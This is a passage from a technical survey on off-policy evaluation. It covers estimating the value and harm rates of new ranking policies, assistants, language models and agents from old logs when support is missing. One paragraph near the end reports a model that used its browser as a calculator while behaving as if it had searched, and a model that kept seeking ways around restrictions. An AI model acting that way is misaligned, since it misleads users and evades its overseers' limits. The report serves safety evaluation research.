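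A system that shows a whole list of items collects information about each of them, even if it never varies the list. Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies*, use the randomness in users' clicks to replace the randomness missing from the system. They want to estimate what follows a click, such as a purchase, and they weight each purchase by

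(probability of a click on the item under the new policy)/(the same probability under the old policy).

In their example, the old policy always shows three items in the same order, and users click them with probabilities 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The new policy varies the order, which changes these probabilities to 0.55, 0.39 and 0.48. Purchases of the third item therefore get a weight of 0.48/0.2 = 2.4. Ordinary importance weighting fails because the old policy never shows five of the six possible orders.

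The method is unbiased if every item that would get clicks under the new policy also got some under the old one, and if the value of a click doesn't depend on the rest of the list. The first condition fails if the new policy would bring clicks to an item that the old system never displayed. The second is plausible when a purchase depends mainly on the product's own page, but it would fail if people bought a product because the alternatives beside it looked worse.

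The click probabilities also have to be estimated. The old policy never showed the third item at the top, so the value of 0.48 depends on a model that separates an item's appeal from the advantage of its position. Other users may have seen the item elsewhere in their lists, which would help fit the model, but the evaluator still relies on that model for rankings that aren't in the logs. Tanaka and colleagues show that the bias depends on errors in the ratio of the two click probabilities, so errors that scale both by the same factor cancel. They report much lower bias than earlier ranking methods in synthetic and real-world experiments with fully deterministic logs. However, if the outcome of interest is the click itself, the weights cancel the logged clicks and the estimate is essentially the click model's prediction.

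### Variation from other policies, times and places

Actions missing from one log sometimes appear in another team's log. In their work on rotating policies, Strehl, Langford and their co-authors treat a collection of different loggers as a single random one. For example, if another team's assistant executes 10% of the time, and a combined log takes a tenth of its records from that assistant and the rest from the policy behind Log A, executions have an overall probability of 0.01 and a weight of 10. Combining the logs this way is sound if the two teams' requests are interchangeable, or if the context records how they differ. If the other team works on test machines, where an execution does harm only 2% of the time, the combined log gives a harm rate of 0.006 instead of 0.024.

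Natsubori and Ushiku's cross-domain method extends this idea to logs from other hospitals, countries, devices or groups of users, and is meant for cases that include new actions. It requires some similarity in outcomes between the domains. For an action with no records in the domain of interest, only knowledge about the domains can justify assuming that similarity.

Tamano (2025), in *DOLCE*, looks for variation in the past. Imagine a hospital rule that forbids a drug while a patient's blood pressure is above some limit. Given the current reading, patients above the limit have no chance of receiving the drug. Among patients who had the same reading an hour ago, however, some have since dropped below the limit and received it. The method therefore calculates the weights from the earlier context:

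w = P(target policy takes a | earlier context)/P(old policy takes a | earlier context).

It then uses these weights in a doubly robust estimator, which corrects the outcome model's predictions for untreatable patients using the model's errors on treated patients with the same history.

This works if the model's error depends only on the earlier context and the action, not on the current context. If the model underestimates the drug's risk by two percentage points for patients whose pressure has fallen, it must also underestimate it by two points for those whose pressure has stayed high. Tamano trains the model to satisfy this condition on the logged records. The condition can't be checked for patients who couldn't receive the drug, because the logs don't contain their outcomes on it.

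In a synthetic test with 1,000 records and five actions, the standard estimators' errors rose steeply as the share of cases with only one possible action grew. The new estimator stayed almost unbiased, and its 95% intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time. But in the default design, the effects of the current and earlier contexts were additive, so it lacked the interaction that would have violated the method's central assumption.

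The test on real data provides little evidence about missing support. It used about 16,000 intensive care stays to estimate how often blood pressure would be adequate an hour after a decision about vasopressors. All four estimators gave 0.953 or 0.954, and the true value is unknown. The effective sample size of ordinary weighting was 85% of the number of stays, so overlap was already good.

When the old policy is a fixed rule with a sharp threshold, cases just on either side of the threshold are nearly alike but received different actions. In *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies*, Narita, Okumura and colleagues (2023) compare these cases, which social scientists call a regression discontinuity design. For each case, the method averages the old policy's probability of each action over a small neighbourhood of similar contexts. It then estimates the difference in outcomes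 between two actions from cases where both occur nearby. Finally, it adds that difference to the old policy's average outcome for every decision that the new policy would change.

To evaluate an arbitrary policy this way, Narita and colleagues assume that the difference between two actions is the same in every context. For example, an assistant that always executes on machines with a sensitivity score of up to 0.5 and always refuses above it has a harm rate of 0.025 under the earlier harm curve. At the threshold, executing is 0.15 worse than refusing.

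| New threshold for executing | Estimated harm rate | True harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.040 | 0.043 |
| 1 (every machine) | 0.100 | 0.200 |

Without the assumption, the estimated difference is still right for cases at the threshold, so the method remains useful for small changes to the threshold. It also works well with many context variables, because it uses every record near the threshold and doesn't need several records near any one point.

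In simulations, the method had smaller errors than both an estimator that used only a small randomised segment of the data and a regression on the log of a deterministic algorithm. The researchers also applied it to Mercari, an online marketplace that used a deterministic rule to choose which customers got a coupon. They predicted that offering the coupon to more customers would bring in more revenue than it cost. The method suits this case if the additional customers resemble those who narrowly missed out, but the prediction becomes less reliable the further the offer extends.

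### Changing the policy to fit the log

When no assumption seems safe, the operator can look for a policy that the log can evaluate. Sachdeva and colleagues study this for the case where an algorithm searches a large set of policies for the one with the best estimate. Missing support can mislead such a search even with unlimited data, and they prove how large the damage can be. If outcomes range from r_min to r_max, there are always circumstances in which the chosen policy falls short of the best one by at least

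(r_max − r_min) × (largest unsupported mass of any policy in the set).

Suppose every action the old policy could take is harmless and every other action does harm. Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) then estimates a harm rate of zero for every policy, so a search over these policies may return the one that puts the most probability on actions the old policy could not take.

They compare three remedies. *Action restriction* removes unsupported actions and rescales the probabilities of the remaining ones, as in the restricted version of the target policy for Log A. The system then can't choose the removed actions, even when they are best. It also has to calculate the old policy's probabilities at every new decision, and after several rounds of retraining, it has to do this for every old policy in the series.

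*Reward extrapolation* keeps the unsupported actions and fills in their outcomes. The conservative version assumes the worst possible outcome, which for Log A means h = 1. The alternative is to predict the outcomes with a regression model, as in a doubly robust estimator.

*Policy restriction* admits only policies whose unsupported mass is at most κ. On Log A, κ = 0.01 would allow a policy that answers with probability 0.4 and executes with probability 0.01. Its worst-case interval runs from 0.004 to 0.014, so its estimated value stays in that range whatever we assume about executions. The researchers enforce the limit through the average weight, which falls short of 1 by the unsupported mass. In practice, they add a constant to every reward before weighting. The constant adds nothing for unsupported decisions, so a larger constant pushes the search toward policies with less unsupported mass.

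If the operator has no limit in mind, the constant has to come from a validation set, which again requires a value for the missing outcomes. The proposed rule, MinSup, uses the estimated value of a policy that takes the rarest supported actions, with no weight above 100. In effect, it assumes that actions the old policy never took have outcomes similar to those of actions it rarely took. In Log A the rarest supported action is answering, so MinSup would assign executions a harm rate of 0.01.

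The experiments used neural networks on CIFAR10, a set of images in ten classes, and on a dataset about credit-card fraud. Plain IPS got worse as the share of unsupported actions grew, and action restriction did poorly as well, probably because it often removed the best action. Policy restriction and the doubly robust estimator did well on both datasets. When the regression model saw fewer of the input features, the doubly robust estimator deteriorated, while policy restriction, which uses no such model, was unaffected. With MinSup, its accuracy on CIFAR10 fell only from 88.4% to 84.7% as the share of unsupported actions rose from 43% to 81%. (The caption of the results calls these figures error rates, but the selection method with access to the true labels has the highest ones.)

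Sachdeva and colleagues therefore recommend policy restriction. Their evidence concerns the search for a good policy, where the result doesn't have to be a policy anyone had in mind at the start. An operator who has to judge one particular assistant learns only that it lies outside the permitted set, and gets no estimate for it. Policy restriction can still help the operator decide how often a release may execute.

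### Collecting the missing records

The remaining option is to have the old system occasionally take the missing action at random and record the probability of taking it. This exploration replaces an assumption about h with data, and it can be limited because the log already covers everything else.

Suppose the assistant's operator requires a harm rate below 0.05, which the target policy meets if h is below 0.46. Ten random executions would establish with 95% confidence that h is below 0.46 if at most one of them did harm. If the true rate is 20%, the chance of that result is 38%. With thirty executions, up to eight could do harm, and the chance rises to 87%. About six of the thirty would be expected to do harm, roughly as many as if the target policy itself were run on 300 random requests.

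A precise estimate costs more. If the experiment is expected to produce k harmful executions, the relative standard error of the estimated h is

√((1 − h)/k).

If the harm rate h is 0.20, estimating it with a relative standard error of 25% takes about 13 harmful executions, and reducing that error to 10% takes about 80. Eighty failures are trivial if each is a bad headline, but they may not be if each one deletes files. The experiment is out of the question for a drug that kills patients.

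The operator can make exploration safer by executing commands only on unimportant machines, or by having a person approve each command. But the logs then cover only executions under those precautions, so the gap in support remains if the target policy would execute commands without them.

An operator can extend exploration in steps, using a smoothness bound to decide how far to go. In the sensitivity-score example, allowing some random executions on machines with scores between 0.5 and 0.6 would reduce the unsupported mass from 0.05 to 0.04. With L = 1.2, the interval would narrow from 0.0074–0.029 to 0.0103–0.0266. The steepest recorded slope would also rise from 0.6 to 0.72, a warning that estimating L from the earlier records would have given too low a value. If the harm rate jumped at some higher score, the operator would discover the jump only through executions that caused harm.

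## Language models and agents evaluated from logs

When a language model answers a prompt, the context x is the prompt and the action is the whole response. The model builds the response from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, based on the prompt and the text so far, and the system draws one. The probability of the response is the product of the drawn tokens' probabilities, so the importance weight is also a product:

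w = Πₜ π(aₜ | x, a₁…aₜ₋₁) / π0(aₜ | x, a₁…aₜ₋₁).

The weight becomes more variable with every token, as trajectory weights do over a long treatment. An evaluator with access to both models can calculate it without generating text, by feeding the logged response to each model (*teacher forcing*) and adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens.

### Support depends on the sampling rule

The formula that turns a language model's scores into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero. If the old system sampled directly from these probabilities, it could have produced any response, so shared support holds for every new model with the same vocabulary. This guarantee has little practical value because a log will rarely contain a response that the new model would have written word for word. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens.

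When responses are long, even a small difference between the models can greatly increase the number of records needed. Suppose the log-weight per token averages 0.03 under the target model. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) calls a difference of this size tiny. By Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule, the log needs about e^D records, where D is the average log-weight of a whole response under the target model. That is about 20 records for 100-token responses, about 8,000 for 300 tokens, and over 3 million for 500 tokens.

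Many systems truncate the distribution before they sample. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens at each position, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The system gives all other tokens a probability of zero and rescales the probabilities of the tokens it kept. At a temperature of zero, it always takes the most probable token, which makes the policy deterministic.

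Truncation can remove support even when both policies use the same model. Suppose the old system excluded tokens with a total probability of 2% at each position, and the new one samples without truncation. A 100-token response from the new system then has a 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87% chance of containing at least one token that the old system could not have chosen at that position, so the unsupported mass is about 0.87.

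Teacher forcing can hide this problem completely. If the evaluator takes both models' probabilities before truncation, they are identical, so every weight is 1, the effective sample size is 100%, and the estimate is the old system's average outcome. The correct propensities are the ones rescaled after truncation. They give each logged response a weight of 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 0.13, which reveals the missing 87%. Safety filters that block certain tokens cause the same problem. Landesberg and Narayan therefore ask that any service supplying probabilities report whether it applied such a filter and rescaled the remaining probabilities.

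Most of the unsupported responses in this example would differ by an unlikely word or two from a response the old policy could have produced, and their outcomes may well be similar. But that similarity has to be assumed, because the importance weights contain no information about outcomes.

### Which part of the evidence is missing

Unlike a hospital with a new prescribing rule, an operator of a language model can usually run a new model on old prompts without showing users the responses. How hard it is to evaluate the new model from logs therefore depends on what information the operator still lacks.

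An evaluator who cannot run the new model has only the logged responses and their weights. This is unusual, because computing the weights requires the new model's token probabilities, and anyone who can obtain those can usually generate text as well. It might happen if a developer gave an outside evaluator probabilities for the logged text but no access to the model.

More often, the evaluator can generate as many responses as needed but can't afford to have experts grade them all, so only the outcomes of these actions are missing. For an agent that operates a website or a computer, generating new responses is not enough, because each action changes what the agent sees next and the log contains the environment's reactions only to the old agent's actions.

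### Reweighting old responses or grading new ones

Landesberg and Narayan compared logged and fresh responses on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous models. The logging policy was Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B. The four target policies were the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a different system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a policy that gave deliberately confusing and unhelpful answers. GPT-5 graded every response, and the researchers treated its grades as the truth. A much smaller model, GPT-4.1 nano, scored the same responses at about a sixteenth of the cost.

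Their preferred method, which they call Direct, has the new model answer the prompts and the cheap judge score every answer. Expensive grades on a small sample then show what a given score is worth. The method fits a curve f from the judge's score S to the grade Y, which may level off but never fall, and estimates the policy value as

V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ f(Sᵢ) + (1/|L|) Σ (Yᵢ − f(Sᵢ)), where the second sum is over the set L of graded answers.

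For each answer in the second sum, the curve is fitted without that answer. This estimator has the same form as a doubly robust one, but the evaluator chooses at random which answers to grade, which guarantees good overlap.

The researchers ran 13 estimators with five sample sizes, five grading budgets and 50 random seeds. The table gives the share of policy pairs that each estimator ranked correctly, averaged over all these settings (guessing would give 50%).

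| Method | Uses fresh responses | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Self-normalised IPS | no | 38% |
| IPS with stabilised weights | no | 47% |
| Doubly robust, raw weights | yes | 78% |
| Doubly robust, stabilised weights | yes | 91% |
| Judge's scores without calibration | yes | 91% |
| Direct | yes | 92% |
| Direct, allowing for response length | yes | 94% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from using fresh responses. Even uncalibrated scores from a cheap judge ranked the policies far better than any reweighting of the log. Calibration matters more for estimating the policies' values than for ranking them. Nominal 95% intervals from uncalibrated scores never contained the true value, while intervals that allowed for uncertainty in the calibration curve contained it about 95% of the time. Direct, using all the prompts and 5% of the grades, ranked 99% of policy pairs correctly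 at a fourteenth of the cost of grading everything.

The researchers were surprised that the stabilised weights failed, because the effective sample size looked excellent. Stabilising had raised it from below 1% to between 82% and 95% for the three targets that differed from the logging policy. The procedure replaces each weight with a function of the judge's score that averages 1 and either only rises or only falls as the score increases. It then combines several such functions to minimise the estimate's variance.

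This largely explains the high figure. An effective sample size of 95% means the weights have a standard deviation of only 0.22 around 1, whereas the raw weights ranged from 10⁻¹³⁰ to 10². Weights that close to 1 give an estimate close to the logged responses' average grade, whichever policy is being evaluated. That would also explain why stabilised IPS had a typical error of only 0.025, about the same as Direct, even though it ranked policies no better than chance. The researchers calculated the errors without the unhelpful policy, and the remaining policies were close in quality, so the old model's average was a reasonable estimate for each.

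### The coverage bound

Landesberg and Narayan explain the failure with a lower bound on the standard error of any estimator that weights logged outcomes. Choose a region T of prompts and responses that matters to the target policy. Let α be the probability that the target policy's response falls in T, and β the same probability for the logging policy. Then

standard error ≥ σ · (α/√(βn)) · √(1 + χ²),

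where σ is the smallest standard deviation of the outcome for any prompt and response in T. The chi-square divergence χ² measures how differently the two policies spread their responses *within* T. The proof keeps only the part of the variance that comes from noisy outcomes in T, and drops everything else.

In Log B, for example, if T contains only executions, α is 0.1, β is 0.001 and σ is 0.4. The region contains only one action, so χ² is zero, and the bound for 10,000 records is 0.4 × 0.1/√10 = 0.0126. The actual standard error of IPS is 0.0142. The bound's usefulness depends on the choice of region. If T contained only refusals and answers, σ would be zero because refusals never do harm, and the bound would be worthless.

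For text, the researchers define T by how unlikely a response is under the target model, measured as the average negative log-probability per token. T includes every response that scores below the 90th percentile of the target's own responses, so α is 0.9. *Target-typicality coverage* (TTC) is the share of logged responses in T. The researchers advise against relying on logged data when TTC is below 0.70.

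A high TTC does not guarantee support. In the assistant example, Log A contains only refusals and answers. These make up the least surprising 90% of the target policy's decisions, so the log has a TTC of 100%. A log generated at temperature zero could also have a very high TTC because its text is highly probable, even though it lacks almost every response that a sampling policy would give.

The table below gives the measured values. Its fifth column is the part of the bound that depends on coverage, 0.9/√TTC, and its last column is the researchers' figure for the whole factor by which the bound inflates the error.

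| Target policy | Effective sample size, raw | Effective sample size, stabilised | TTC | Coverage part | Whole factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copy | 26% | 99% | 80% | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Changed system prompt | 0.6% | 95% | 49% | 1.3 | 60.5 |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82% | 19% | 2.1 | 23.8 |
| Unhelpful | 0.4% | 85% | 26% | 1.8 | 37.6 |

Most of the inflation in the standard error must come from χ², the mismatch within the regions typical of the targets. Landesberg and Narayan conclude that the old model rarely visited these regions, but coverage of 19% to 49% is not rare, and by itself would at most double the standard error. The policy with the best coverage of the three also has the largest inflation factor.

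The evaluator calculates that mismatch from token probabilities, and the row for the identical copy shows that these probabilities were faulty. The copy's weights should all have been 1, its effective sample size 100% and its TTC 90%. Very small errors per token could have caused this. If the errors in the log-weights were normally distributed, a standard deviation of 1.2 for a whole response of a few hundred tokens would be enough to reduce the effective sample size to 26%. The researchers suspect rounding and inconsistencies in the service that supplied the probabilities. They found only one hosting company with reliable teacher forcing, and the large closed providers did not offer it for chat models.

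They acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of faulty probabilities from that of poor coverage. Their best evidence that coverage matters on its own is a simulation with exact weights. When the policies differed by a medium or large amount, lengthening the sequences from 25 to 400 tokens reduced TTC from above 0.8 to below 0.01 and increased the error of IPS from about 0.02 to 0.5. The error of scoring fresh sequences stayed near 0.01. But the simulated outcome depended only on the first token and random noise, so an evaluator who knew that could have weighted by the first token alone and avoided the collapse.

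Even with better probabilities, the 94% in the ranking results would measure agreement with GPT-5, which supplied the reference grades, rather than with the people who wrote the prompts. GPT-5 and the cheap judge both come from OpenAI and may share some preferences. GPT-5 also graded each response only once, with random sampling, so its grades contain some noise.

### When the judge's errors change with the policy

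Fresh responses from the new model remove the need for overlap with the old model's responses. But if all the expensive grades are for the old model's responses, the evaluator must assume that the curve fitted to those grades is also right on average for the new model's. Landesberg and Narayan call this assumption *transport*. They recommend grading 50 to 200 of the new model's responses to test whether the average error is zero.

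In the benchmark, the copy, the changed prompt and the larger model passed this test. The unhelpful policy failed because the calibrated judge overrated its answers by 0.31 on a scale of 0 to 1. In a separate experiment on programming tasks, GPT-4o mini overrated its own answers by 0.065. Errors can also cancel to an average of zero, for example when a judge overrates dangerous answers and underrates harmless ones.

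### Reweighting by meaning

An evaluator who has grades only for the old model's responses could try to correct the judge using the graded responses that most resemble the new model's. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) does this without token probabilities, which suits models that are available only through an interface. It converts every prompt and response to an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It then weights the graded responses so that their embeddings resemble those of the new model's responses as closely as possible.

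The method measures resemblance by optimal transport, the smallest total distance over which one would have to move one set of points to turn it into the other. Since the weights themselves are free to vary, the solution is simple. Each of the new model's N responses passes a share of 1/N to the nearest labelled response. In practice, the algorithm spreads the share over several near ones, which makes the calculation faster and more stable. The estimate is

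V̂ = (1/N) Σⱼ ĝ(z̃ⱼ) + Σᵢ wᵢ · (gᵢ − ĝ(zᵢ)),

where ĝ is the judge's score, z̃ⱼ is a response from the new model with its prompt, zᵢ is a labelled one from the old model, and gᵢ is its human label. Unlike ordinary importance weights, these always add up to 1, and the correction can't vanish because the labelled responses are all improbable under the new model.

The correction works only if the new model's responses lie in regions of the embedding space where the old model also produced responses. The judge's error must also change gradually with the embedding, which is the same kind of smoothness that Khan and colleagues assume for outcomes. If that error changes by at most L per unit of distance, the bias of the correction is at most L times the average distance between a new response and its match.

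The smoothness condition applies to the judge's errors, not to the outcomes. If the judge correctly scores one command as dangerous and a similar one as harmless, the outcomes can differ sharply while the errors stay small. The condition fails when the judge's scores don't reflect the difference. In Log A, the labelled response nearest to an execution might be an answer that explains the same command in words. If the judge predicts a harm rate of 0.01 for both, the correction finds no error on the answer and so leaves the prediction for the execution unchanged. The estimate is then 0.005, as it was for the doubly robust estimator with the same wrong prediction.

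Small words with large consequences also tend to have little effect on embeddings. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, observe that two texts that differ only by a negation may be close together in embedding space yet lead to very different results. Using longer embeddings to separate them can require many more labels. If the old responses vary in d₀ independent directions, part of the error shrinks only as n^(−1/d₀), where n is the number of labels. With ten directions, halving that part takes about 1,000 times as many labels.

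Xiang and colleagues tested the method on human preferences from Chatbot Arena and from RewardBench 2, a benchmark for models that predict such preferences. They estimated how often people preferred the target's response to an opponent's. A group of small models served as the judge.

| Average error in the estimated win rate | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly robust | 0.125 | 0.088 | 0.065 |
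| Unweighted correction | 0.139 | 0.086 | 0.075 |
| OTROPE | 0.103 | 0.049 | 0.010 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 as the only judge | 0.159 | 0.153 | 0.228 |

OTROPE had the smallest average error in every column, but its error for Claude 3.5 Sonnet varied widely between repetitions, with a standard deviation of 0.077. The doubly robust estimator used weights estimated by a classifier because the true probabilities were unavailable.

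A further experiment suggests that much of OTROPE's advantage came from that classifier's weakness. When the researchers replaced the semantic embedding with simple counts of words and word pairs, the doubly robust error fell to 0.023 for GPT-4 and 0.006 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared with 0.013 and 0.006 for OTROPE. Since word counts worked about as well as a representation of meaning, these tests don't show that the correction succeeded because of closeness in meaning.

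In their main simulation, the researchers used an embedding that contained the exact direction in which outcomes varied, which a real evaluator wouldn't know. They tested only single responses and average preferences, and left conversations and other sequences of decisions to future work.

### Simulating the environment of an agent

To follow an agent for more than one step, the evaluator needs to know how the environment would have reacted to it. A *world model* trained on the log predicts those reactions. Liu and colleagues present one called ADWM for agents that act through text. In WebShop, one of their test environments, the agent reads a simulated shopping page, issues a command such as a search or a click on "buy now", and receives the next page.

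ADWM compresses each observation into a list of numbers. It simulates the next observation by diffusion, starting from random noise and removing the noise in small steps, guided by the history and the agent's latest action. A small adapter turns the result into input that the new agent can read. The agent then chooses its next action, and this repeats until the model predicts that the episode is over. Another component predicts the reward at each step. The estimated policy value is the average total reward over many simulated episodes.

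This avoids weights altogether, but the simulator uses a guide that is hard to justify in theory. As the simulator removes noise, the guide favours observations after which the new agent's later actions would be probable. In a real environment, the next page depends on what the agent has done, not on what it is likely to do next. If the method divided by the old agent's probabilities, as importance weighting does, this extra factor would average 1 under shared support and drop out. It remains because the method omits those probabilities, which are unknown. The researchers regard the omission as a way to keep the simulation close to the logged data. The guide seemed to help in practice. In a test on WebShop with one random seed, removing it lowered the correlation with the true ranking from 0.90 to 0.30.

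Liu and colleagues evaluated ADWM in four text environments: WebShop, a question-answering task, a household game and a set of science experiments. They made five versions of a published agent, which acted at random in 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of steps, and compared ADWM's ranking of the five with the ranking from actual runs. A correlation of 1 between the two rankings means they have the same order, and swapping two adjacent versions lowers it to 0.9.

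Across six comparisons, the correlation ranged from 0.67 to 0.90 and averaged 0.82. The next-best method, self-normalised weighting, averaged 0.48. The researchers attribute its successes to numerical ties between weights too small for the computer to represent. When actions were random 50% of the time, whole-episode weights spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude.

These results are weak evidence that the simulator can compare different agents. Five of the six comparisons have only five data points each, and the 95% interval for one of them runs from −0.91 to 1. The versions in these five comparisons differ only in how often they act at random, so ranking them by how rarely they do so would probably work well without a simulator. The sixth comparison is more demanding because it mixes versions of two differently trained agents. Its correlation was 0.81, with an interval from 0.23 to 1, but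 both agents came from the same family as the one that produced the log. The study measured only rankings, so it provides no evidence that the estimated values are accurate.

A simulator extrapolates whenever the new agent does something that the log doesn't contain. The researchers state that their experiments don't cover agents whose actions are completely outside the logged data. A simulator trained on Log A would have data on what users do after refusals and answers, but none on what a machine returns after a command. ADWM keeps its simulated observations close to those in the log, which prevents absurd results but also makes unprecedented ones unlikely. After a command that deletes a folder, it would tend to produce an observation and a reward similar to those in the log. Errors can also accumulate, because the agent chooses its next action based on the simulated observation.

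### A health coach with eight choices

Importance weighting is more practical if the evaluator doesn't treat the text as the action. In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, Ozolcer and Bae (2025) studied a coach that answers questions about data from users' wearable devices. They left the language model unchanged and evaluated only two choices made before each reply. The coach could use no tool, search the web, run code or send an email, and it could write a concise or detailed answer, which makes eight possible actions.

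The weights stay small because there are so few actions. The coach used a tool in 26% of turns late in conversations, so a policy that always uses one has a typical weight of about 4 there. To preserve overlap, this policy chose among the three tools in the same proportions as the old coach had in similar situations. The researchers capped all weights at 50, which affected at most 0.29% of them.

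The coach's logs didn't include propensities, so Ozolcer and Bae estimated them with classifiers. For the choice of tool, the predicted probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by about 16 percentage points on average. If the true probability of using a tool is 0.26 and the estimate is 0.42, the weight is 2.4 instead of 3.8. The coach also chose its tools based on the whole conversation, and the recorded features may not capture everything in it that affected both the choice and the user's satisfaction.

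Seven students used the coach and rated 280 of its replies. The policy of always using a tool had the highest estimated value, 0.304 (95% interval 0.001 to 0.524), compared with 0.044 for never using one. This ranking depends on how the researchers combined their measures. Always using a tool scored slightly worse on satisfaction and worse on an unweighted score for successful tool use and engagement. It scored higher only on a total that gave more weight to tool success for users who understood health information well.

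The average also did not show differences between users. For those with low health literacy but high confidence in their abilities, always using a tool lowered estimated satisfaction by 1.4 standard deviations compared with never using one. However, the researchers divided seven people into four groups, so each group's estimate rests on about two people. This result is not reliable, but it is a reason to collect more data on such users.

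Ozolcer and Bae claim to estimate only the value of individual turns. Average ratings fell from 4.36 in the first five turns to 4.12 after the fifteenth. A coach that always used a tool would lead users into different conversations, and weights for single turns can't correct for the difference.

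## Rare harms and the behaviour a changed agent adds

Every rated reply from the health coach helps estimate average satisfaction, but when the outcome is a harm that occurs once in 10,000 requests, nearly every record shows no harm. Even if the evaluator runs the new policy itself, the relative standard error for a rare harm is about one over the square root of the number of harmful records, as with the random executions. A relative error of 10% therefore requires about 100 harmful records, or about a million requests when the harm rate p is 1 in 10,000. An outcome that occurs half the time needs only 100 requests for the same relative error.

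Showing that harm is rare takes fewer requests than measuring its rate. If 30,000 requests cause no harm, the 95% upper limit on the harm rate is about 1 in 10,000. But a policy whose true rate is 1 in 10,000 has only a 5% chance of causing no harm in 30,000 requests, so a policy must be much safer than that to pass this test reliably.

With a log from another policy, the number of records needed for a relative error of ε is about

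w̄/(pε²),

where w̄ is the average weight of the target policy's harmful records. If the old policy took the harmful actions a hundredth as often as the new one, the million requests become 100 million records.

### Overlap where the harm is

Only the weights of harmful records appear in this formula, so actions that never do harm drop out, as Owen's remark about outcomes of zero implies. To estimate a harm rate by weighting, the evaluator therefore needs π0(a|x) > 0 only where π(a|x) · m(x, a) > 0. This condition is weaker than shared support, but a log can satisfy shared support almost everywhere and still fail the weaker condition wherever it applies.

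Suppose a new assistant behaves like the old one in 99.9% of its decisions and otherwise uses a tool the old one didn't have. The tool causes harm in one use out of ten, and nothing else causes harm, so the harm rate is 1 in 10,000. Every logged record has the same weight, 0.999, so the effective sample size equals the number of records. The unsupported mass of 0.001 could change an average satisfaction score on a scale from 0 to 1 by at most 0.001, which hardly matters. For the harm rate, however, the worst-case interval runs from 0 to 1 in 1,000, and its upper end is ten times the true rate.

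We can detect the gap from the average weight here only because all the weights are equal. If harmless differences between the policies gave the weights a standard deviation of 0.5, we would need about a million records before the average's shortfall below 1 reached two standard errors.

The share of the target policy's *harm* that comes from unsupported actions is more relevant. It is 100% in this example and five sixths in Log A, where the unsupported mass is 10%. The evaluator can't calculate this share without the missing outcomes, so it helps to count the records of each dangerous action separately.

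### Average loss in the worst cases

A harm rate counts a deleted temporary file and a deleted database alike. If the log records the size of each loss, an operator may prefer to know the *conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR), the average loss in the worst α of cases. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits*, obtain it by estimating the whole distribution of outcomes,

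F̂(t) = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ · 1{yᵢ ≤ t}.

For each threshold t, F̂(t) is the IPS estimate of how often the outcome is at most t. The evaluator can calculate the mean, variance or CVaR from F̂. A doubly robust version adds a model of the distribution and corrects it with weighted data. Because of the weights, F̂ can exceed 1, and the doubly robust version can also fall as t rises. The researchers therefore adjust both curves to make them valid distributions.

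If outcomes lie between 0 and D, an error of ε in the estimated distribution causes an error of at most εD/α in CVaR. For Log B, the tighter of the two bounds for the weighted estimator shows that ε is at most 0.38 with 95% confidence. For the worst 1% of cases (α = 0.01), this guarantees only that the CVaR error is at most 38D, which is useless because the error can't exceed D anyway. Guaranteeing an error below 0.1D would take about 400 million records.

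Typical errors are smaller than the guaranteed bound, but they depend on very few records. Suppose a harmful execution has a loss of 100 and a harmful answer has a loss of 1. The target policy makes a harmful execution in 2% of requests, so the average loss in its worst 1% is 100. With self-normalised weights, the estimate from Log B is close to 100 if the log contains at least one harmful execution. One such log in seven contains none, and the estimate is then about 0.4.

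Missing support affects the tail more than the average. An unsupported mass of 1% can change the average by at most 1% of the outcome's range, but it can make up the entire worst 1% of cases. Log A therefore puts no upper limit on this CVaR other than D. For Log A, F̂ rises only to 0.9, which amounts to giving the missing tenth the largest possible outcome. That is the worst case if the outcome is coded as a loss, and the best case if it is coded as a reward.

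The experiments in Huang and colleagues' main text provide little evidence about rare disasters, because they estimated CVaR for the worst half of outcomes from logs in which no weight could exceed 10. Even in this setting, an outcome model that estimated the overall distribution fairly well gave poor risk estimates, because it was inaccurate in the regions that mattered. A sequel, *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes* (2022), extends the doubly robust method to sequences of decisions.

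### New abilities and old logs

There is a general argument that an old agent's logs tend to lack the records most needed to estimate the harms of its replacement. Developers often release a new agent because it can do something the old one couldn't, such as use another tool or work on a task for longer. The old logs contain no records of this new behaviour. It is also a likely source of unknown harm, because the developers have had time to find and reduce the harms of the old behaviour, and because an agent that can buy, send or delete things can do more damage than one that only writes text.

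New behaviour can also appear without a new tool. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe a behaviour they call "calculator hacking", which appeared with OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The trade publication IT Brief reports OpenAI's account of a long-running model that kept looking for ways around restrictions at which earlier systems tended to stop. Logs from those earlier systems would contain little evidence of what happens when a model continues past that point.

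The argument's weak point is its assumption that updates add behaviour, because some updates only remove it. If an update drops a share r of the old policy's decisions and scales up the rest in proportion, every remaining record has a weight of 1/(1 − r). For example, if an operator removed executions from the policy behind Log B, the remaining weights would be 1.001. The log would then yield an estimate of 0.001 for the new harm rate, with a standard error of 0.0003, which is as precise as a live test of the same length.

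An update that rebalances old behaviour is also manageable if the changes are moderate. If no action becomes more than c times as likely in any context, no weight exceeds c. Since V(π) = E₀[wy] and harm is never negative,

V(π) ≤ c · V(π0).

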